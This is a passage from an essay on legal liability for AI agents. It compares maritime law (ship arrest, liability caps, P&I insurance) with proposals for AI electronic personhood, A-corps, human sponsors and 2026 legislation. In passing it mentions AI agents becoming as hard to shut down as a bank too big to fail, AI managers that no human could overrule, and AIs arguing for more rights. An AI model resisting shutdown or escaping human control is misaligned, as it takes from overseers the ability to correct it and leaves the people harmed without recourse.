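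Ship law offers some support for treating developers this way. The American cap applies to shipowners, and a developer is more like the shipbuilder. In the Dali case, federal investigators also faulted the builder, Hyundai Heavy Industries, and Maryland intends to pursue it separately. But suing a builder can be slow. Grace Ocean and Synergy also sued Hyundai, and The Maritime Executive's *US Court Says Dali Lawsuit Against Hyundai Should Be Heard Elsewhere* reports that a Pennsylvania judge dismissed their case in August 2026 because it belonged in another court. The two companies have appealed.

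### What shipping does about empty defendants

Many shipowners have long split their fleets, putting each ship in its own company so that a claim over one ship cannot reach the others. This defeats the sister-ship rule, because on paper each owner has only one ship. A 1983 South African statute goes further by allowing the arrest of an "associated ship", which can belong to a different company if the same people control both companies. This is very close to Zucca's proposal for entities under common control, though neither would help against an anonymous owner.

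A one-ship company is still much better for victims than an AI agent with no money, because its owner could lose the capital invested in a hull that may be worth tens of millions of dollars. Admiralty also pays people injured in accidents before people who chose to do business with the ship, which Anderson argues solved a problem that company law still struggles with. Suppose an AI company has $100,000 and owes $100,000 to a victim and $80,000 to its hosting company. In an ordinary bankruptcy, they would share the money in proportion to their claims, and the victim would get about $56,000. With an admiralty-style priority, the victim would get all $100,000. The hosting company would then have a reason to ask about the agent's safety before giving it credit. AI law could copy this rule fairly easily, but it wouldn't help victims when there is no money to distribute.

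Most of the money for large shipping claims comes from insurance. Shipowners insure each other through mutual associations known as P&I clubs, which share the largest losses among themselves. But clubs traditionally reimburse an owner only after the owner has paid the victim, which is little use to the victim if the owner is bankrupt. The international rules on oil pollution therefore require tankers carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil to be insured, and allow victims to claim directly from the insurer. The tanker's owner is liable without proof of fault, in return for a cap on that liability.

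Carey (2023), in *Contractual and tortious maritime liability regimes and the introduction of autonomous vessels*, suggests that liability without fault may also be the logical answer for collisions involving autonomous ships, although collision law has depended on fault for centuries. Carey draws on the maritime lawyer Barış Soyer, who argues that dividing blame among the people behind complicated software would be slow and expensive, and nearly impossible if the software had learned to do something its designer never intended. Both points apply equally to AI agents outside shipping.

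Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to make people more careful when insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful when insurers cannot. A customer whose premium stays the same regardless of care has little reason to spend money on safety. In that case a minimum asset requirement may work better, though it can shut out people who are careful but poor. Insurers can send a surveyor to inspect a ship, but it is much less clear whether they can judge the safety of an AI agent as reliably, and a deployer may not know much about the model it rents.

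AI insurance has also become harder to buy. *Three Ceilings* (2026) describes standard clauses, available since January 2026, that let American insurers exclude generative AI harm from general business policies. The insurer W.R. Berkley has a complete AI exclusion for some professional and management policies. In the paper's model of markets for expert services, a provider's inability to pay is the main obstacle to a credible promise in three of 24 situations with insurance and in eleven without it. The figure of eleven depends on the assumption that a provider's own capital is 15% of its insured resources. Even if insurance helps this much, a law requiring it now might keep many small deployers out of business until insurers became willing to cover them.

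### Should AI have a cap at all?

The traditional argument for a shipowner's cap is that people will invest in a risky business if they know the most they can lose. Insurers can also price a risk more easily when it has an upper limit. Arbel and colleagues use similar reasoning for what they call A-corps, companies through which AI agents would own property and make contracts. They favour limited liability for the human owners, as with ordinary companies, unless there is evidence against it. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) argues, by contrast, that company law already struggles with the moral hazard of limited liability and that extending similar protection to AI would make the problem worse.

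Shavell's model suggests that a cap is least harmful when it is high enough to keep care worthwhile and somebody is certain to have the money to pay it. In the earlier example, a cap of $60 million backed by insurance that charges careless customers more would preserve the incentive to take care, while a cap of $30 million would destroy it. Nobody knows the right numbers for AI. Shipping has centuries of accidents to learn from, but the worst AI accidents may not resemble anything that has happened so far.

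US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from many civil suits over errors their products make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them to serve clients. The developer would have to publish technical documentation, and would lose the protection if it had been reckless. For the claims it covers, the Act would cap the developer's liability at zero. The professional would remain responsible, which is reasonable if the professional can spot the error and has insurance. But some insurers are now excluding AI from professional policies, and a doctor cannot repair a defect in the model.

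New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would do nearly the reverse. It would treat chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). Legislators introduced the bill on October 5, 2026. It passed its first committee two weeks later, and in mid-November it was still before the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

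The bill also covers businesses that distribute chatbots made by someone else. Making a small business strictly liable does not give it more money to pay damages, so a badly injured customer might recover very little from it. The provision that makes a provider liable even if it did not supply the chatbot directly to the user is more useful to that customer.

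## Whether an AI legal person would shield the people behind it

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons". An electronic person is an AI system or robot with legal personality, so it can owe damages in its own name. The resolution was not binding, and it listed this status as one of several ways to deal with robots that cause harm. The others included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and limited liability for manufacturers and owners who paid into the fund, much like the cap on a shipowner's liability.

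The electronic person drew most of the criticism. Opponents feared it would become a liability shield, a legal arrangement that stops a claim from reaching the people behind an activity.

### The argument against electronic persons

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant set out this objection in detail later in 2017. They accept that a legislature could make a robot a legal person. Legal personality is a fiction that lawmakers use when it suits them, and they have given it to companies, religious idols and a river. A legal person can also have some rights and duties without having others. American companies, for example, have nearly every constitutional right but cannot refuse to incriminate themselves in a criminal trial. A legislature would therefore have to decide exactly which rights and duties a robot should have. Leibo and colleagues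 start from almost the same premise but favour personhood for some AI agents.

Bryson and her co-authors then point out that rights and duties have little effect if nobody can enforce them. Ecuador's constitution gives nature rights and lets anyone in the country sue to protect them, and in 2011 private citizens used that provision to stop a road expansion that was damaging a watershed. By contrast, there is still no reliable way to sue the United Nations. The International Court of Justice decided in the 1940s that the UN could bring claims against states, and the UN's responsibility for its own breaches was confirmed half a century later.

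If robots could owe damages, people would have a reason to use them for anything likely to lead to a lawsuit. The usual remedy is veil piercing, in which a court looks past a company or other legal person and holds its owners liable. Bryson and her co-authors doubt that this would work well enough, quoting two scholars of company law who wrote that it happens "freakishly", like lightning. That may be too pessimistic. Robert Thompson's 1991 study of about 1,600 American cases found that judges pierced the veil in roughly 40% of them, though less often for accident victims than for people with a contract. But those cases involved ordinary companies, which always have people behind them, and a court may find nobody behind a robot that no human directs.

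The only remaining source of compensation is the robot's own money. A law could make its creators put some in an account, but the account can be emptied. A court can still send a human with no money to prison, but prison would mean little to a robot.

Their main example is the International Tin Council, which a group of states had set up. As they tell it, the states used the Council to try to corner the world tin market, and the Council took on large debts. The price of tin collapsed and the Council could not pay. In 1989 the House of Lords held that the creditors had made their contracts with the Council, so the states behind it owed them nothing. The Council was an unusual kind of legal person, and the judges could find no rule in English or international law that let them look behind it. (The states later paid part of the debt in a settlement.)

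In one way the danger is greater than the case suggests, because the creditors had chosen to do business with the Council and could have asked the states for guarantees, whereas someone injured by a robot has no such chance. But the judges were stuck because nobody had specified who would pay if the Council could not. A legislature that created electronic persons could specify this in advance, and Bryson and her co-authors say it would have to.

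Companies have already tried to avoid liability for what their chatbots say. In 2024 Air Canada denied responsibility for wrong advice that its website's chatbot had given a passenger about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called this "a remarkable submission", and ordered the airline to pay. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes a wrongful-death suit against Character.AI by the mother of a fourteen-year-old boy. The company argued that its chatbot's words were speech that users had a right to receive, and that product liability law did not apply because the company provided a service. In May 2025 the judge accepted neither argument. Air Canada's defence would have been much stronger if the law had recognised chatbots as persons.

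### Adding a defendant or replacing one

Bryson and her co-authors do not discuss ships, but their argument applies to some parts of the ship model, depending on what happens to the owner's liability. Arresting a ship lets the claimant seize property while keeping any claim against the owner. An electronic person, by contrast, might be liable instead of its owner.

Suppose an AI agent with $100,000 causes $800,000 of harm because its owner, who has $2 million, set it up carelessly. If the law lets the victim sue both the agent and the owner, the victim can collect the full $800,000. If the victim can sue only the agent, the victim gets $100,000. If the owner can't be found, the victim gets $100,000 under either rule.

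The Parliament's resolution described electronic persons as "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". That wording leaves open whether manufacturers and owners would also be responsible. Other versions of AI personhood are clearer. Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium", named after the fund that a Roman slave could trade with. An agent would have to hold registered capital or insurance, and if the law followed the Roman model fully, its owner would be liable only up to the value of the fund.

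| Arrangement | The owner's own liability | Adds or replaces? |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest of a ship | Unchanged | Adds |
| Shipowner's cap | Stops at the cap | Replaces above the cap |
| Electronic person, with the owner still liable | Unchanged | Adds |
| Electronic person that alone owes damages | Ends | Replaces |
| Digital peculium on the Roman model | Stops at the value of the fund | Replaces above the fund |
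| Personhood only for agents without a known owner | Nobody to sue | Adds |

The objection that an AI legal person would shield the people behind it is therefore strong against a cap on liability and against an electronic person that alone owes damages. It is weak against arrest, because an American ship's liability, which can exist even when the owner is not liable, adds to the claimant's rights without reducing any claim against the owner.

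Making an AI agent liable can protect its owner. In many American states, a defendant who shares the blame with others pays only its own share of the damages. If a jury in the example put 75% of the blame on the agent and 25% on its owner, the owner would owe $200,000. The agent would owe $600,000 but could pay only $100,000, so the victim would receive $300,000 in all. If the law treated the agent as the owner's tool, the owner would have nobody to share the blame with and would owe the whole $800,000. To prevent this reduction, a law that made agents liable would need a provision keeping the owner's liability the same. This problem hardly arises with ships, because courts do not divide the blame between a ship and its owner.

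Personhood for ownerless agents has a similar weakness. The owner with $2 million would save $700,000 by becoming impossible to find. The law can reduce this temptation by keeping the owner liable for as long as anyone might still identify them, but it cannot remove the temptation.

### Why not require a human sponsor?

A simpler rule would forbid anyone to run an AI agent unless a named person or company answers for it. Leibo and colleagues consider two versions. An owner could hold the agent as property, with the right to sell or destroy it, or a guardian could manage its affairs, somewhat as a board of directors manages a company, with a duty to look after it. They argue that an owner or guardian might escape liability by showing that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. Both arrangements also fail if the owner or guardian dies or hides. They compare an agent left in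 that position to an escaped slave, whom courts historically treated as partly a person so that someone could answer for what the slave did, or to an orphan without a guardian.

A legislature can easily solve the first problem by making sponsors liable whether or not they foresaw the harm. The second is harder to solve, but it also affects the solution that Leibo and colleagues prefer, which is to make agents register before doing business. An owner who evades a sponsor rule could evade registration too. If hosting companies and banks can check whether an agent is registered, they can also check whether it has a living sponsor.

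A sponsor rule could also cover what happens when the sponsor disappears. Delaware requires each company to have a registered agent, a person or firm that accepts legal papers for it. If the registered agent resigns, the company has 30 days to name another or it forfeits its charter. A law could similarly give an AI agent's heirs or customers a month to find a new sponsor, and require the hosting company to switch the AI off if they fail.

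Switching off an AI agent might do more harm than good if many people relied on it. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI that settles disputes or supervises other AIs and keeps doing useful work for years after its owner dies. They also worry about agents that become as hard to shut down as a bank that is "too big to fail". In those cases, a court could appoint someone to run the agent temporarily, as courts do with insolvent companies. The agent would need a manager and some money, but not legal personhood.

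### A company that AIs run and humans own

Arbel and colleagues propose a compromise, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which victims could sue directly. AIs would run an A-corp, but humans would have to own it, and a public registry would identify its owners. An owner's death would create no special difficulty, because the shares would pass to the heirs.

The owner gives a secret digital key to an AI manager, which can issue more limited permissions to other AIs. One might be allowed to view network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier checks each permission against the registry before dealing with the AI. Whatever an AI does with a valid permission counts as the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp cannot escape liability by arguing that a subordinate went too far, as ordinary companies sometimes do with employees. A court also doesn't have to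 work out how many AIs were involved or which one made the decision.

If the A-corp harms someone, it can lose the money its AIs need for computing and everything else. Arbel and colleagues expect this to make the AIs careful, because an AI can achieve very little without resources, whatever its goals. The managers would also want to keep the key away from any AI that might waste the money or break the law.

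The A-corp meets several objections to electronic persons. A human is always behind it, the victim can find out who, and judges already have rules for piercing the corporate veil when a company is short of money or was set up for fraud. Arbel and colleagues want judges to apply those rules more readily. Owners would also remain liable for their own negligence and for any wrongdoing they ordered. But an owner who was not at fault would lose only what they had invested, so for those accidents the A-corp is liable in the owner's place. An employer, by contrast, usually has to pay for an employee's carelessness at work even if the employer did nothing wrong.

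They doubt that enough people would use A-corps voluntarily, and expect the law will eventually have to require A-corps for AIs that deal with the public. A pedestrian cannot choose which company's vehicle hits them, and some customers would rather not know whom they are dealing with. Registration would let the pedestrian identify whom to sue but would not ensure that the A-corp had any money, so a mandate would also need to set minimum capital or insurance.

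### Later critics

Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, agrees that governments could make AI systems legal persons but thinks the gaps in existing law are often exaggerated. Making an AI liable would move responsibility away from the people and companies now liable, and would encourage others to shift their risks onto AIs. If the AI owned nothing, a central fund might have to pay the AI's victims. But that would be compulsory insurance, and the AI's legal personality would be "a mere formality".

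Chesterman also finds it odd to rely on veil piercing to reach the human controlling an AI legal person. If a human can manipulate an AI to avoid liability, the AI may not be independent enough to deserve separate legal personality. This problem matters less for a company, which nobody expects to be independent of its owners.

Scholars also disagree about whether fines would deter an AI. Chesterman argues that a fine would influence an AI only if its programming made it pursue economic gain, while Arbel and colleagues think that the need for resources would make almost any capable agent try to avoid losing money. Their argument seems stronger for an agent that plans over months and pays its own bills than for one that has nearly finished its task and will soon have no use for the money.

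In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman prefers making AI systems traceable, imposing strict duties of oversight, and requiring financial security for possible harm. But the chapter does not rule out special companies for AI, provided that any limit on liability is transparent and follows the rules that bind other companies. An A-corp with compulsory insurance would come close to this arrangement.

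Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, are more worried about the rights that would come with personhood. They expect even limited rights to grow, since AIs can be copied and can argue for more rights. A company already has many of the rights of a person, including the right to spend money on elections. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, says that an AI running a company "inherits all those rights too". Hoel and Aguirre's recommendations include keeping AI systems under human control, registering them, and making their decisions readable in court so that the systems cannot serve as a liability shield.

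Legally, an AI that manages a company does not acquire the company's rights, just as a human chief executive does not. But an AI manager that no human could overrule would decide how to use those rights, so the practical effect might be much the same as if it held them. This objection applies to A-corps, which need to own property and make contracts, but barely applies to ships, because courts can seize and sell a ship without giving it any right to spend money.

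### What lawmakers have done

The European Parliament dropped the idea of electronic persons within a few years. In a 2020 resolution, it said that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from somebody building, deploying or interfering with them. In 2024 the EU adopted a directive that extends its law on defective products to software. A developer that sells AI software can now be liable under the directive for injuries caused by a defect, even if the developer was not careless. EU countries are due to apply the directive to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026.

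The directive deals with some of the problems that make ship arrest attractive. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's European representative. The directive also removes countries' option under the old law to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective products. Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if its developers supply it non-commercially, so someone harmed by an agent built entirely from such software could still have nobody to claim from. The directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for people who cannot recover because no business is liable or the liable business is insolvent, but it does not cover businesses' financial losses. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove that someone's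 carelessness with AI had caused harm.

In May 2026 Argentina considered a bill on automated companies, and the bill became part of a wider argument over AI personhood involving President Javier Milei and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Boykey Sidley (2026), in *Crossed Wires*, asks how a legal system designed for humans can hold an AI responsible when the AI may have no human owner. In August the Argentine plan shifted towards making a human or a company responsible.

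At least four American states prohibit AI personhood, according to Hoel and Aguirre. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, and a proposal in Kentucky would do the same. These laws probably do not rule out treating AI like a ship. Idaho's law, for example, also denies personhood to inanimate objects, yet courts can seize and sell those.

Delaware, by contrast, is considering a draft law that would create a new type of business, the Artificial Intelligence Company, with an AI agent as its legally recognised manager. The new companies could sign contracts, own property and be sued, all under state supervision, according to Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, notes that several states already recognise businesses governed through blockchain software, but that Delaware's draft is unusual in specifically allowing AI agents to be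 managers. Delaware's company law matters far beyond the state because nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500.

Hoel and Aguirre compare the proposed company to an LLC with a single member, whose owner normally risks only the money they put into it. If the new companies worked the same way, Delaware would need to require capital or insurance to protect victims. State supervision might identify some dangerous businesses before they hurt anyone. But the draft would exempt many records that companies give regulators from Delaware's freedom of information law, which could make it harder for customers and insurers to learn about earlier accidents.

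James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on October 26 to ask for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). As of November 19, nobody had introduced the draft in the state legislature.
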